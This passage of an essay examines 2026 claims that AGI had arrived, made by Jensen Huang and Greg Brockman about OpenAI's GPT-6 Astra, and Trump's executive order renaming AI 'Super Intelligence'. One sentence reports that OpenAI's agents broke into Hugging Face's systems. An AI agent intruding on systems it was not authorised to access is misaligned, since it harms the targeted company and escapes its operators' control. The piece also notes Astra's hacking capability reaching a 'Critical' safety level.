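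It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had based the claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On an August 26 earnings call, he played down AGI as a goal and said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. What mattered, he told investors, was that AI was already doing profitable work and needed more chips. Eleven days later he made the same case for buying chips when he announced that AGI had arrived, pointing out that it had done so on 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more coming.

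No contract changed as a result, because OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their AGI clause in April. Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

No regulator had to respond either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that America's review of new models was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. September did bring Amodei's call to slow down, a bill to ban superintelligence and the White House accord. But Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, traces that month's alarm to OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neither event had anything to do with whether Astra met a definition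 of AGI.

Share prices are harder to judge, and no published event study appears to cover the announcements. Brockman made his remark on the day Astra launched, so any movement in prices that week could have been a response to the model. Huang's post on Sunday, September 6, would make a better test, because investors had all of Friday to react to Astra and American markets were then closed until Tuesday for the Labor Day weekend. An unusual rise in AI shares on Tuesday morning might therefore reflect the announcement, though a buyer of Nvidia shares would probably have cared more about the 400,000 chips.

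Investors' later behavior is better evidence. On November 19, eleven weeks after Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, Anthropic sold shares to the public and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion. If reaching AGI first decided the race and OpenAI had just done it, a rival should have been worth much less. Investors must have doubted either that OpenAI had reached AGI or that reaching it first would decide very much, though we can't tell which from the valuation.

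So the prediction held up, but people who believe in a real threshold can explain the same facts by agreeing with Marcus that Astra isn't AGI, in which case nothing should have changed. The announcements are better evidence about the label's effect than about whether a threshold exists. By 2026 two of the most powerful men in the industry had declared that the field had reached its goal, and companies carried on much as before.

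One threshold did affect Astra's release. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for hacking ability. When the company found that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, then limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had said in advance what would count as critical and what it would do in response. Nobody had done either for AGI since the Microsoft clause ended.

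### "Super intelligence" by order

President Trump's renaming of AI is the largest change of label so far, and it seems meant to improve AI's image. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that he had been polling his Truth Social followers about new names amid protests over data centres and fears about jobs. "Superior intelligence" won at least one poll. His advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

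He announced the change at the United Nations on September 22. He said the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake and it is not fake". He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in. Sinha quotes him as telling the assembled leaders, "Whoever wins AI…and now I say, whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins."

Trump corrected the name mid-sentence and changed nothing else. This is unusually direct evidence that his belief in a prize came before the new term, because he attached it to the old word before he remembered to use the new one. The same thing happened with a new government body, the "AI Force", which he had called for three days before the speech. By early October it was the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among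 its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

A week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) shows that the order changes little else. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, including an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people.

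The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on November 28, and Giella was still quoting the old definition in early December. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey explains to lawyers that statutes keep their wording for now.

In practice the government now uses both terms. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an October cable to staff extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but exempted legal language and historical records. Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, its project to secure the AI supply chain, calls the project a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department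 announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence, and half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Trump has called people who still do so "the enemy".

The new term does not appear to have changed how fast anyone builds AI or how much they plan to spend on it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, which was also its policy under the old term. Two and a half months is a short time to judge, and the renaming could yet have an effect abroad, since at least one Chinese commentator has read it as a competitive move.

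Researchers chose a name for this technology with an audience in mind long before politicians did. Sinha recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy picked "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when he asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop, largely to set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha argues that such words later distort public concern and derail the law. The renaming has already made one legal problem worse. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) appeared the day after Trump's speech, so within about 24 hours one branch of government had adopted "superintelligence" as a name for all AI and members of another had proposed to ban superintelligence.

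Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to keep the older meaning. He said in December that it would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it, a threshold that Trump's definition removes. The White House has launched a competition for children to explore Super Intelligence. Senator Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and repeated his call for a ban on superintelligence.
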